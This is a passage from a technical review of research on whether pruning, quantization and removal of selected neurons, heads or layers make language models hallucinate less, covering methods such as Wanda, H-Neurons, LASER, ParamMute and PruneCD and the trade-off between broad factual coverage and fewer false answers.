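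If pruning demotes recalled facts in the same way, a model will give false answers to questions it could still get right on another attempt. Its answers should then vary more when it is asked the same question repeatedly, so a consistency check might catch some of the new errors. The check would reduce wrong answers without restoring the correct ones.

### Quantization

Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each one with fewer bits. It replaces each weight with the nearest of a limited number of evenly spaced values. If the weights range from α to β and each gets *b* bits, the gap between neighbouring values is (β − α)/(2^*b* − 1). For weights between −1 and 1, the gap is about 0.008 with 8 bits and 0.133 with 4 bits, so rounding changes a weight by at most about 0.004 and 0.067 respectively. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the memory needed for the weights by three quarters.

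Lowering the precision of a model's weights may preserve facts better than pruning does, since Morris and colleagues found that models made little use of extra precision.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, measured factual recall in Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B after quantization with GPTQ, bitsandbytes and AWQ. GPTQ and bitsandbytes preserved nearly all of the models' accuracy at 8 bits, but all three methods caused consistent losses at 4 bits. The smaller Qwen model lost more than the larger one, and all the models tended to lose more on the kinds of fact they had recalled less well before quantization. Some of the largest losses were on the names of people's fathers and mothers.

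Wang and colleagues call the losses modest overall, and in a few cases accuracy rose. But in a test with questions that linked two facts, accuracy on the first fact fell by as much as 30%, while accuracy on the second fell by about 4% on average. In 2023, Namburi and colleagues had found a larger effect, with 8-bit quantization doing about as much damage as pruning 30% to 50% of the weights. They also quantized the model's activations, which Wang and colleagues did not, so methods may have improved less than the comparison suggests.

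A modest loss of accuracy can come with a large increase in made-up answers. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) tested how often models invented software packages when writing shell commands. The rate rose moderately with 8-bit quantization and sharply with 4-bit quantization. Invented package names can be dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious software under them. These results cover only one kind of answer, but they suggest that accuracy alone is not enough to judge whether quantization is safe.

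Developers who only need to save memory still have good reason to try quantization before pruning. Quantizing to 4 bits saves more memory than pruning to 50% sparsity, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the model retains most facts. Pruning would need a sparsity of at least 75% to save as much memory, well beyond the point where closed-book accuracy declines.

### Truth signals inside a pruned model

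Compression can also affect the signals that a system uses to decide which answers to withhold. In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied probes designed to detect falsehoods from a model's activations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and trained probes on the activations from one of its middle layers. After they pruned half the model's weights with Wanda, the probes were less accurate on every set of statements.

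Fu and colleagues also measured how far apart the activations for true and false statements were, relative to the variation within each group. The separation fell as sparsity rose, but was similar from 20% to 50% sparsity and much lower at 65%. The middle layers separated the statements best at every sparsity level. Fu and colleagues therefore tried removing fewer weights from those layers and more from the others, but the probes got even worse, probably because the other layers lost important weights.

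Their second attempt, TPLO, worked better. It kept the extra protection for the middle layers but set the sparsity of the first ten layers according to how many unusually high Wanda scores each one had. It then adjusted all the layers to keep the average sparsity at 50%. Fu and colleagues also added material based on TruthfulQA to the calibration text. With these changes, detection accuracy reached 88%, and scores on TruthfulQA improved. The TruthfulQA result is hard to interpret, because calibration text based on a benchmark may help a model on that benchmark more than on other questions.

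Fu and colleagues' experiment shows that one way of catching false answers became less reliable after pruning, which matters if a developer plans to prune a model and then filter its answers. They describe the task as "lie detection", but the model didn't write the statements, so the experiment doesn't show that pruning made it give more false answers.

Pruning can also make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) removed whole attention layers from Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, and the gap between confidence and accuracy generally grew as more layers were removed. The gap also changed in ways that accuracy didn't, so a confidence threshold chosen for the original model may not work for the pruned one, even if accuracy has held up. Measuring confidence again on the pruned model should correct some of this. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning*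 (2026) proposes a method that takes the accuracy of a model's confidence into account when choosing which weights to remove.

Quantization may harm probes less. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that simple probes could detect false answers in models with 4-bit weights. It tested three chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

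### Fewer hallucinations in summaries

The strongest evidence in favour of pruning is Chrysostomou and colleagues' study of summaries. They define a hallucination as content that the source document doesn't support. In one example, a model's summary gives the boxer Amir Khan's birthplace as Boston, when the article gives it as Bolton.

They started with seven models but dropped Falcon 7B and the smallest OPT-IML model because pruning made them much worse at predicting text. They dropped magnitude pruning for the same reason. This left three Llama 2 models, Mistral 7B and OPT-IML 30B, which they pruned to 50% sparsity with Wanda and SparseGPT, in both the unstructured and 2:4 patterns. Each model summarised 1,183 documents from five datasets, three of news articles, one of legal contracts and one of medical trials. It summarised each document three times, using a differently worded prompt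 each time.

Chrysostomou and colleagues used three automatic measures to estimate how faithful the summaries were. Two were versions of SummaC, which uses a separate model to judge whether sentences in the document support each sentence of the summary. The third, HaRiM+, compares how probable the words of the summary are with and without the document. They then divided the original model's faithfulness score by the pruned model's, so a ratio below 1 means that the pruned model scored higher. The table shows the ratios for one version of SummaC, averaged over the five datasets.

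| Model | SparseGPT, unstructured | SparseGPT, 2:4 | Wanda, unstructured | Wanda, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| OPT-IML 30B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

A ratio of 0.79 means that the original model's score was 79% of the pruned model's, not that hallucinations fell by 21%. Pruned models had a significantly lower estimated risk in 284 of 300 comparisons, which covered every combination of model, dataset, pruning method, pattern and measure. The benefit generally grew with sparsity. For Llama 2 13B with unstructured Wanda pruning, the ratio was 0.98 at 10% sparsity, 0.90 at 30% and 0.73 at 50%.

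After pruning, the summaries were about as similar to human-written ones as before. With SparseGPT, similarity rose significantly in 19 of 100 comparisons and fell in 11. With Wanda, it rose in 20 and fell in 26.

People then compared summaries of 100 news articles from two of the original models and their pruned versions, without knowing which model wrote which. The table shows how many times they chose each model's summary for each question.

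| Question | Llama 2 7B | Pruned | Mistral 7B | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which has more hallucinations? | 31 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Which omits more crucial information? | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| Which repeats itself more? | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Which is closer in meaning to the document? | 28 | 21 | 31 | 23 |

For Llama 2, the human judgements support the automatic measures. For Mistral, the difference is only two summaries, which could be chance, although the automatic measures had reported a clear improvement. The human judges also found that both pruned models left out more important information and repeated themselves more, and they more often rated the original models' summaries as closer in meaning. Some of the reduction in hallucinations may therefore come from the pruned models' summaries conveying less information.

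Chrysostomou and colleagues think pruning lowers hallucination risk because it removes parametric knowledge, which makes the model rely more on the document. Their evidence is that summaries from pruned models shared more words and phrases with the source. In Mistral, the correlation between this overlap and the estimated hallucination risk across sparsity levels reached −0.97. The 2:4 pattern, which had the lower risk in most cases, also produced more overlap than unstructured pruning in 114 of 150 comparisons.

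However, copying also raises the automatic scores directly, because a sentence taken from the document easily matches it. That could explain why Mistral's improvement was much clearer in the automatic scores than to human readers.

### Why the summaries don't settle the question

A model could avoid every hallucination in this study by copying the document's first two sentences, but it has no text to copy when a user asks for an obscure person's birthday. The study also measured faithfulness to the document instead of truth, so a true detail from the model's memory counted as a hallucination. *PruneHal* (2025) is limited in the same way as evidence about recalled facts. Its method deletes some of the data that a model stores about its input, and it reduced the share of hallucinated sentences in one model's image descriptions by 21% to 25%.

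Jin and colleagues' contrast between recall and reading fits Chrysostomou and colleagues' explanation. At 50% sparsity, a model has lost some of its ability to recall facts but can still read a document, so its memory should interfere less with its use of the text. Jin and colleagues found that pruning could help when memory and the document conflicted. OPT-30B became 9.7% more accurate on DisentQA, where the correct response is to ignore memory and give the document's made-up answer.

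In the Llama 2 models, however, overlap with the source fell until sparsity reached 30% and rose above its original level only near 50%, while the estimated hallucination risk was already falling before then. Greater reliance on the document's wording can't explain that early improvement. Pruned models might also copy because they have become worse at rephrasing, which would be consistent with their repetition and omissions. Neither team measured recall and faithfulness in the same pruned models, so weaker memory remains a plausible explanation that nobody has tested directly.

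If this explanation is right, pruning makes summaries more faithful for the same reason that it makes closed-book answers worse. A pruned model could then be useful in a retrieval system. Jin and colleagues recommend this use, but Wen and colleagues' results are a reason for caution in languages such as Swahili, where a pruned model often failed to produce an answer even when given the passage.

### Reciting text and stating facts

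Pruning also makes models less likely to recite their training data. Researchers test this by giving a model the start of a passage from its training data and checking whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Recitation can expose private information or copyrighted text, so reducing it is useful in itself.

*Pruning as a Defense* (Gupta, Waghela and colleagues, 2025) applied magnitude pruning to Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. The largest model recited 2.2% of the passages before pruning, 1.4% after pruning across all its layers and 0.8% after pruning only its attention layers. Its perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, rose from 7.42 to 8.20 when all layers were pruned and to 10.79 when only the attention layers were. The recitation figures are noisy, since one unpruned model recited about 1.5% of the passages in one set of tests and 0.5% in another.

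In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (October 2026), Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro reported a much larger reduction without such a drawback. They searched for attention heads that GPT-2-XL could lose without getting worse at predicting Wikipedia text, and switched off 729 of its 1,200 heads. The number of 32-token passages it recited fell from 5,540 to 473, while perplexity improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Switching off the same number of heads at random reduced recitation further, to 330 passages, but raised perplexity to 146.82. Badly damaging a model can also reduce recitation, so a low count alone is weak evidence that a method is good.

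A model can stop reciting a passage without losing the facts in it. Suppose pruning lowers the chance of choosing each right token from nearly 100% to 95%. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting 32 tokens in a row right is only 19%, but an answer that takes one token is still right 95% of the time. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's measurements are consistent with this explanation. In recited passages, the margin between the model's first and second choices of token fell by about half after pruning, but one token still ranked clearly first.

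Less recitation also doesn't imply fewer false answers, because a recitation test doesn't measure whether a model that has lost a fact abstains or invents an answer. Neither study measured false answers to questions, and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge that the benchmarks they used may not reflect factual recall.

### The missing counts of abstentions

Searches for this report found no test of a generally pruned model that separately counts correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions on closed-book questions. Jin and colleagues report only the share of answers that exactly match the reference. Their prompts included a solved example and did not invite the model to abstain, so many of the lost correct answers probably became wrong ones, but their figures can't confirm this.

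Research on another kind of compression suggests that models don't automatically abstain when they lose information. *Compression-Aware Abstention* (2026) studies systems that save memory by discarding part of what a model has stored about its prompt, which sometimes removes evidence it needs. Telling the model it could abstain made it refuse too broadly. Special training worked better, teaching the model to answer when the evidence survived and abstain otherwise. A pruned model may need similar training for facts missing from its weights, although this is harder because there is no shortened text to show what was lost.

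*$S^3$* (2026) shows what we could learn from the missing counts. It edits the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B without pruning them and tests the edited models on SimpleQA. The table compares the baseline with two edited versions. The paper's hallucination rate is wrong answers divided by attempted questions, while the last column uses Jackson and colleagues' definition.

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Wrong, as a share of attempts | Hallucination rate |
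|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 826 | 3,384 | 116 | 80.4% | 96.7% |
| Null | 873 | 3,225 | 228 | 78.7% | 93.4% |
| Sub | 682 | 2,969 | 675 | 81.3% | 81.5% |

The Null version, which the paper recommends, gave 159 fewer wrong answers and 47 more correct ones, so it is a valid but small mitigation on these questions. The Sub version has by far the lowest hallucination rate and the best net score, but it lost 144 correct answers while avoiding 415 wrong ones. Withholding the baseline's answers at random until 415 wrong ones were avoided would have lost only about 101 correct ones.

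## Removing selected neurons, heads and layers

General weight pruning removes stored facts along with everything else it cuts. Targeted removal could do less damage if researchers could find and remove the parts of a model that produce false answers while keeping the parts that store facts. To find the parts that produce false answers, researchers first need to understand how a model recalls a fact.

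### How a model recalls a fact

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier research that divides recall into two steps. Given the prompt "The capital city of France is", the feed-forward parts of the early and middle layers first collect attributes of France, such as its language, currency and cities. Attention heads in later layers then select the attribute needed to complete the prompt.

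Either step can fail. To find out which one had, Yu, Cao and colleagues gave three models prompts from a set of about 80,000, each with a single right answer. They used the logit lens, which turns the output of an intermediate layer directly into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the right answer never reached the top 1% of tokens while the model processed the subject, they concluded that the model had not retrieved the fact. If it did but the model still answered wrongly, they concluded that the model had picked the wrong attribute.

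| Model | Accuracy | Errors: fact not retrieved | Errors: wrong attribute picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The cut-off is generous, because the top 1% of Llama 2's vocabulary contains 320 tokens, and the logit lens gives only approximate results, especially for early layers. However, a second experiment supports the division. Yu, Cao and colleagues added random noise to the model's representation of the subject and checked whether the model now ranked the right answer above its original false one. It did so in 55% of trials when it had picked the wrong attribute, but in only 14% when it had not retrieved the fact. In the first case, the model had apparently ranked the right answer close behind the false one before the noise was added.

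How much removal can help depends on the kind of failure. If a model never retrieves a fact, removing parts of it cannot supply the fact, and the best possible result is that the model abstains. If it retrieves the right answer but gives another, removing the parts that favour the other answer could let it give the right one. Removal can also destroy knowledge.

Yu, Cao and colleagues repaired both steps by fine-tuning instead of removing anything. They trained each model to favour the right answer in its early feed-forward layers and to suppress the wrong one in its later attention layers. Llama 2 then correctly answered 47.6% of the reworded Natural Questions items it had got wrong and kept 95.5% of its correct answers, compared with 41.8% and 82.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the training data included the right answers, so the method corrects errors that someone has already found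 and does not stop a model from inventing answers to other questions.

### Neurons that predict false answers

A neuron in a feed-forward layer computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed pattern to the layer's output in proportion to that number. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that contribute more when a model gives a false answer. They found them as follows:

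1. The model answers questions from TriviaQA ten times each. The researchers keep 1,000 questions that it always gets right and 1,000 that it always gets wrong without ever abstaining.
2. GPT-4o marks the tokens that contain the answer itself, leaving out phrases such as "The answer is".
3. For each neuron, the researchers divide the size of its contribution by the size of the layer's whole output, and average this over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens.
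4. They train a classifier to distinguish the answer tokens of false answers from everything else. A penalty on the classifier's weights pushes most of them to zero.
5. The neurons that still have positive weights are the "H-Neurons".

The neurons made up only 1 to 35 of every 100,000 in the six models tested, but they predicted false answers fairly well. For Llama 3.3 70B, a classifier using these neurons correctly judged 82.7% of TriviaQA answers, compared with 68.4% for one using the same number of random neurons. The figures were 74.3% and 66.9% for biomedical questions, and 96.7% and 69.6% for questions about invented things. The one clear exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose classifier was right only 43.1% of the time on invented things, compared with 50.6% for random neurons.

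The neurons' activity also predicted false answers in the pretrained versions of the models, and later training changed the neurons relatively little. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that hallucination begins in pretraining.

To see what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors between 0, which switches them off, and 3. They then measured four kinds of what they call over-compliance, meaning that a model satisfies a request at the expense of truth or safety:

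- answering a question with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers
- accepting false information in a supplied text
- abandoning a correct answer when the user writes "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- following harmful instructions

Compliance generally rose as the factor increased, though not steadily in every model. The average slopes were about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones, which suggests that switching the neurons off changes compliance by only a few percentage points. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that a model that invents an answer is complying with the user's expectation of one.

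If they are right, switching the neurons off should weaken the tendency to answer without removing any facts, which would be ideal for reducing hallucination. But none of the four tests measures how often a model answers ordinary closed-book questions falsely or declines to answer them. The test with false information in a supplied text also suggests that suppressing these neurons could make a model less faithful to supplied documents even when they are correct.

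Gao and colleagues considered damage to the model's knowledge when they chose the strength of the classifier's penalty, which they based partly on how well the model still did on TriviaQA with the neurons switched off. However, they report compliance rates, not the number of correct answers lost. They also write that suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough on its own for effective control, because it has to be balanced against the model's helpfulness.

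### What happens when researchers switch them off

In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model (*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*). They selected two to nine of the 348,160 neurons in each model, depending on the questions.

Detection still worked, as measured by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 0.5. Gemma scored 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on the biomedical questions of BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. MedGemma's scores were slightly lower but followed the same pattern.

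The intervention gave a less encouraging result. The table shows the share of 500 questions each model answered correctly, using five random seeds.

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Neurons off | Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Switching the neurons off lowered accuracy in both models. Cavus and colleagues call this a significant causal effect beyond the random baseline, but their significance tests compare the suppressed model with the unchanged one, not with the random baseline. On TriviaQA, suppressing the selected neurons led to about 12 fewer correct answers out of 500, compared with 7 fewer when intervening on random neurons from the same layers. On BioASQ, the random intervention changed accuracy by 1.8 points in the opposite direction, twice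 the effect of the selected neurons. There is therefore only weak evidence that the selected neurons matter more than others in the same layers.

Cavus and colleagues did count the correct answers lost to suppression, but they graded refusals as incorrect, so their results do not show whether users would receive fewer false answers. They also did not test the models' other abilities, so they cannot rule out that suppression slightly damaged the models overall.

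Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, measured errors directly and found almost no effect. They searched for the neurons separately in six subjects, then switched them off in three models and asked 200 new questions per subject. The share of wrong answers rose by 0.19 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Tripling the activations changed it even less. Most of their tests ask a model to choose between given options, such as whether a piece of code is vulnerable, so the model has little room to abstain and the results provide weaker evidence about recalled facts. Still, if the neurons strongly controlled false answers, some change should have appeared. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the neurons are markers of hallucination but can't be used to change it.

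The way neurons are selected helps explain why removing them has so little effect. When two neurons have correlated activations, a classifier trained with a penalty that favors using few neurons tends to keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily. Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of the 22 neurons selected for Gemma correlated strongly with at least one neuron outside the selection. When they repeated the selection on resampled data, 45% to 69% of the neurons that appeared in at least one of two selections appeared in both. When they used a different penalty, which spreads weight across correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection ranked among the top neurons.

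The selected neurons also depended on the question dataset. The selections for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, those for TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and those for BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found something similar when they pruned attention heads. Removing different sets of heads reduced the recitation of training data, which they take as a sign that memorisation is spread across many heads.

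Deleting a handful of H-Neurons leaves other neurons that carry much of the same information. Deleting whole groups of correlated neurons might have a larger effect, but these groups are also more likely to include neurons the model needs for other purposes. Nobody has shown that deleting them would reduce false answers.

The neurons look more useful for measuring confidence. A system could leave them in place, read their activations and withhold suspicious answers. The classifier that Cavus and colleagues trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.868 on BioASQ without further training, but the one they trained on BioASQ scored only 0.626 on TriviaQA. Vaddi and Vaddi tested more varied subjects, and the average AUROC fell from 0.783 within a subject to 0.563 on a new one. Developers would therefore have to check such a filter on each kind of question.

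### Removing components of a weight matrix

Layer-selective rank reduction, or LASER, does not switch off individual neurons. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, apply a standard technique called singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix of weights as a sum of simpler matrices:

*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + σ₃*u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one pattern in the layer's input (*v*) and produces one pattern in its output (*u*). The number σ measures the term's strength, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. LASER keeps the strongest terms in one chosen matrix and drops the rest, often more than 90% of the total. Sharma and colleagues chose the matrix and the number of terms by trying many combinations on a fifth of each dataset, then tested the best one on the remainder.

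The results were surprisingly good for a method that involves no training. The table shows accuracy before and after LASER on CounterFact, a set of simple factual prompts, and on three other tests.

| Test | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 13.1% → 24.0% | 35.6% → 37.6% |
| WikidataQA (BigBench) | 51.8% → 65.9% | 59.5% → 62.0% |
| HotPotQA | 19.6% → 19.5% | 16.5% → 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 54.9% → 55.6% | 50.5% → 56.2% |

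The gains on CounterFact came mostly from cutting the later feed-forward layers, while cutting the early ones did harm. The gains were largest for facts that rarely appeared in GPT-J's training text. If removing weights always destroyed rare facts first, one would expect the opposite. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the model had stored these facts weakly, and that the weaker components of the matrix obscured them.

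They tested this by keeping only the weaker components. The model then tended to give either a wrong answer of the right type, such as another language when asked for someone's mother tongue, or a common word such as "the". A simplified example shows how this could hide a correct answer. Suppose the prompt asks for the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, and the two groups of components give these scores:

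| Next word | Strong components | Weak components | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| German | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| the | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The complete matrix ranks "the" first, although neither the weak components nor the rest do so on their own. Without the weak components, "French" ranks first. LASER appears to have uncovered a better answer here, and the model did not become less likely to answer. Sharma and colleagues also report that the questions GPT-J answered correctly after a small reduction were still answered correctly after larger ones, so the gain did not come from replacing one set of correct answers with another.

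This is the best evidence that removing part of a model can improve its recall, but it is weaker evidence about hallucination. In most of the corrected cases, GPT-J had originally produced a word such as "the" or "of", which is an error but not a plausible false statement. The rise of 10.9 percentage points in accuracy therefore doesn't mean that hallucinations fell by the same amount. Llama 2, which started with higher accuracy, gained only 2 points.

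The best setting also differed between tests, so a chatbot would need a single setting that works for every question or a way to choose one for each. The method slightly worsened GPT-J's perplexity on its training text, from 4.8 to 4.9 or 5.0, depending on the type of matrix. The three language models that Sharma and colleagues tested are now old, and the results do not show how much noise of this kind remains in current models.

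### Making a model rely on supplied documents

PH3 and ParamMute suppress parts of a model that favour memory over the prompt, so that the model is less likely to give a wrong answer from memory when a document in the prompt contains the right one.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, found "memory heads" in the later layers that bring in remembered facts, and "context heads" that bring in facts from the prompt. When the two sources disagree, the outputs of these heads compete. Their method, PH3, identifies the heads by path patching, which replaces one component's output with its output from another run and measures the effect on the final prediction. It then prunes the attention heads that favour the unwanted source, without changing the weights of the others.

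Pruning memory heads makes a model rely more on the prompt, and pruning context heads makes it rely more on memory. Jin, Cao and colleagues tested this pruning method, PH3, on eight models, the largest of which was Llama 2 13B. They report that it could increase the use of memory by 44.0% or the use of the prompt by 38.5%, and that it improved results on open-domain question answering.

*CUB* (2025), a benchmark of methods for making models use supplied text, adjusted the number of heads to prune for each dataset and for whether the model was meant to use its memory or the prompt. A developer would have to know in advance which source to trust, but the documents may be better on some questions and the model's memory on others.

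The two-step account of recall suggests that PH3 leaves much of the knowledge in place. Earlier feed-forward layers retrieve the attributes, while the memory heads are in the later layers, where the model selects an answer. Pruning these heads would then block one route by which a fact reaches the answer. However, if a fact cannot reach the answer, storing it does not help a user who asks a closed-book question.

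Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, compared neuron activity when a model's answers agreed with a document and when they contradicted it. In Llama 3 8B, more neurons were active during the contradictory answers, mainly in layers 20 to 29. ParamMute switches off the feed-forward parts of the eight layers where this difference was largest. A second stage, called adaptation, fine-tunes the model to answer from the documents.

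Huang and colleagues tested it on questions where the model's usual closed-book answer contradicted an accurate document. The table shows how often the model's new answer matched the document and how often it matched the wrong closed-book answer, averaged over six sets of questions.

| Version | Matches the document | Matches wrong memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with documents | 63.4% | 10.9% |
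| Suppression only | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Adaptation only | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Both | 69.5% | 6.2% |

Adaptation alone produced most of the improvement. Adding suppression reduced answers from wrong memory by a further 0.8 points and hardly changed the share that matched the document. Suppressing random feed-forward layers instead of the selected ones made a modest difference, with 67.7% of answers matching the document and 7.2% coming from wrong memory.

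Other measurements suggest that suppression on its own does considerable damage. Huang and colleagues found that without a document, suppression raised the perplexity of the correct answer from 28 to 262, which means the typical probability of each correct token fell from about 3.5% to 0.4%. With the document in the prompt, perplexity rose from 7.4 to 46.9, so the suppressed model was less likely to produce the right answer even when the prompt contained it. In a separate comparison, its answers were also less similar to the document's than the original model's were. This is hard to reconcile with the improvement in the table.

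Adaptation restored the model's ability to use documents, lowering perplexity to 1.6 when they were provided, but without them perplexity became too high to measure. This increase is partly due to the training objective, which rewards a gap between the probability of the right answer with a document and its probability without one. The model can widen this gap by making the right answer less likely when no document is present. ParamMute therefore trains the model not to give correct answers from memory, as well as reducing the influence of false memories.

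The model's memory was wrong on all the test questions, so they could not show how many correct answers ParamMute would lose. ParamMute may suit a system that always supplies good documents, but these results give no reason to expect fewer false answers to closed-book questions. In a second benchmark, ConFiQA, the supplied texts contained made-up facts, so greater faithfulness to them meant more false answers. On the simplest questions, the share of answers that matched the made-up facts rose from 26.2% to 81.2%.

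### Subtracting the predictions of a pruned copy

PruneCD uses pruning to make a deliberately worse copy of a model, then steers the full model away from the copy's predictions. This is a form of contrastive decoding, a way of choosing each token by comparing a stronger model with a weaker one. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, score each possible next token as:

score = log *p*(full) − λ log *p*(pruned)

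The two probabilities come from the full and the pruned model, and λ sets the strength of the subtraction. In one example from the paper, Llama 3.1 8B names Herbert Henry Asquith as the British prime minister who followed Arthur Balfour, but the right answer is Campbell-Bannerman. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model gives "Herbert" a probability of 40% and "Campbell" 35%, while the pruned model gives them 50% and 10%. With λ = 0.5, the score of "Herbert" is log 0.40 − 0.5 log 0.50, or −0.57, and that of "Campbell" is 0.10. "Campbell" scores higher because its probability depends much more on the removed layers.

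The formula alone could also favor nonsense, since a token with a tiny probability in the full model would score highly if its probability in the pruned copy were much smaller. PruneCD therefore considers only tokens that are plausible under the full model.

Yu, Lee and colleagues choose which layers to prune by skipping one layer at a time and measuring how far the model's score drops on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. They prune those that cause the largest drops when skipped. The method works only because pruning these layers makes the model less truthful.

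An earlier method, DoLa, took the weaker predictions from an intermediate layer of the full model. Yu, Lee and colleagues found that this layer gave every token in the vocabulary almost the same probability, so subtracting its predictions hardly changed the ranking. On average, 0.4 of the layer's 25 most probable tokens were among the full model's top 25, compared with 15.5 for the pruned copy.

The next table compares ordinary decoding with PruneCD. The first two columns of results come from TruthfulQA, where an answer such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative.

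| Model | False answers | Informative answers | TriviaQA correct | Natural Questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.1% → 7.2% | 42.0% → 85.2% | 67.0% → 67.5% | 37.0% → 37.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.2% → 8.6% | 44.7% → 65.7% | 52.3% → 53.4% | 30.8% → 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.6% → 33.5% | 51.3% → 87.5% | 33.4% → 34.2% | 18.8% → 19.4% |

With PruneCD, the two larger models gave informative answers much more often on TruthfulQA and false answers less often. They did not do this by abstaining, so PruneCD probably uncovered better answers. The smallest model also gave many more informative answers, but its rate of false answers rose by almost 7 percentage points, so PruneCD mainly made it answer more often.

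Yu, Lee and colleagues chose the layers using questions from TruthfulQA, which may partly explain the large gains on that benchmark. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which are better tests of recall, accuracy rose by only 0.5 to 1.1 points. The method also raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 3 to 5 points, so its benefit isn't specific to facts.

Small changes in accuracy can hide larger changes in individual answers. When Yu, Cao and colleagues tested DoLa on Llama 2 7B, the model kept only 69.6% of its originally correct answers to Natural Questions, although it also corrected some of its errors. The published accuracies for PruneCD show only the net change and do not separate wrong answers from abstentions. They could reflect either a slight improvement in recall or many corrected answers offset by almost as many new errors.

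PruneCD preserves the model's knowledge because it leaves every weight in place, but this means it offers none of the savings developers usually prune for. It has to run the full model and the pruned copy side by side. In Yu, Lee and colleagues' test, generation slowed only slightly, from 35.8 to 33.7 tokens per second, but the second set of activations takes extra memory.

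## Encyclopedic coverage against fewer false answers

PruneCD leaves a model's knowledge in place, but most ways of avoiding false answers also lose some correct ones. This narrows the model's encyclopedic coverage, the range of common and rare facts it can state correctly from memory. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) give the extreme example of a model that never hallucinates but is useless because it only writes "I am a language model". They ask whether a model can avoid all false statements and still cover everything that is true.

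### Consistency and breadth

Their work builds on language generation in the limit, a mathematical setting that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, and it stands for the set of all true statements. The learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the target, but no indication of which one. It receives strings from the target one at a time, and after each it must write a new string. It succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, everything it writes belongs to the target.

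Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can always succeed if the list is countable, meaning that its candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This was surprising because Gold and Angluin had shown decades earlier that no algorithm can identify the target for most interesting lists. But the new algorithm became reliable by writing an ever narrower range of strings.

Kalavasis and colleagues define two goals for a learner that trains on random examples from the target. It is consistent if, with probability approaching 1 as the number of examples grows, it can write only unseen strings from the target. It generates with breadth if, with probability approaching 1 as the number of examples grows, it can write every unseen string from the target. To achieve both, it must be able to write all of the target's unseen strings and no others.

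They prove that no program that writes one token at a time can achieve both goals when the target is impossible to identify. If one could, someone could identify the target by comparing the strings the program can write with the candidates. The result covers today's language models, including those that call tools.

Suppose the strings are the positive whole numbers. One candidate language contains all of them, and each of the others leaves out a single number. A learner has seen a million examples, but not 7,000,001. Either the target language leaves that number out, or the number has not come up yet. The learner therefore risks an error if it can write the number and an omission if it cannot. More examples will settle the doubt about any particular number, but infinitely many others will still be unseen.

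However, the loss of breadth in this example can be tiny. Suppose the learner can write every unseen number except the smallest. If the target leaves out 7,000,001, the learner stops making errors once all the smaller numbers have appeared. If the target contains every number, the learner never makes an error and leaves out only one number at a time, but it still fails the definition of breadth.

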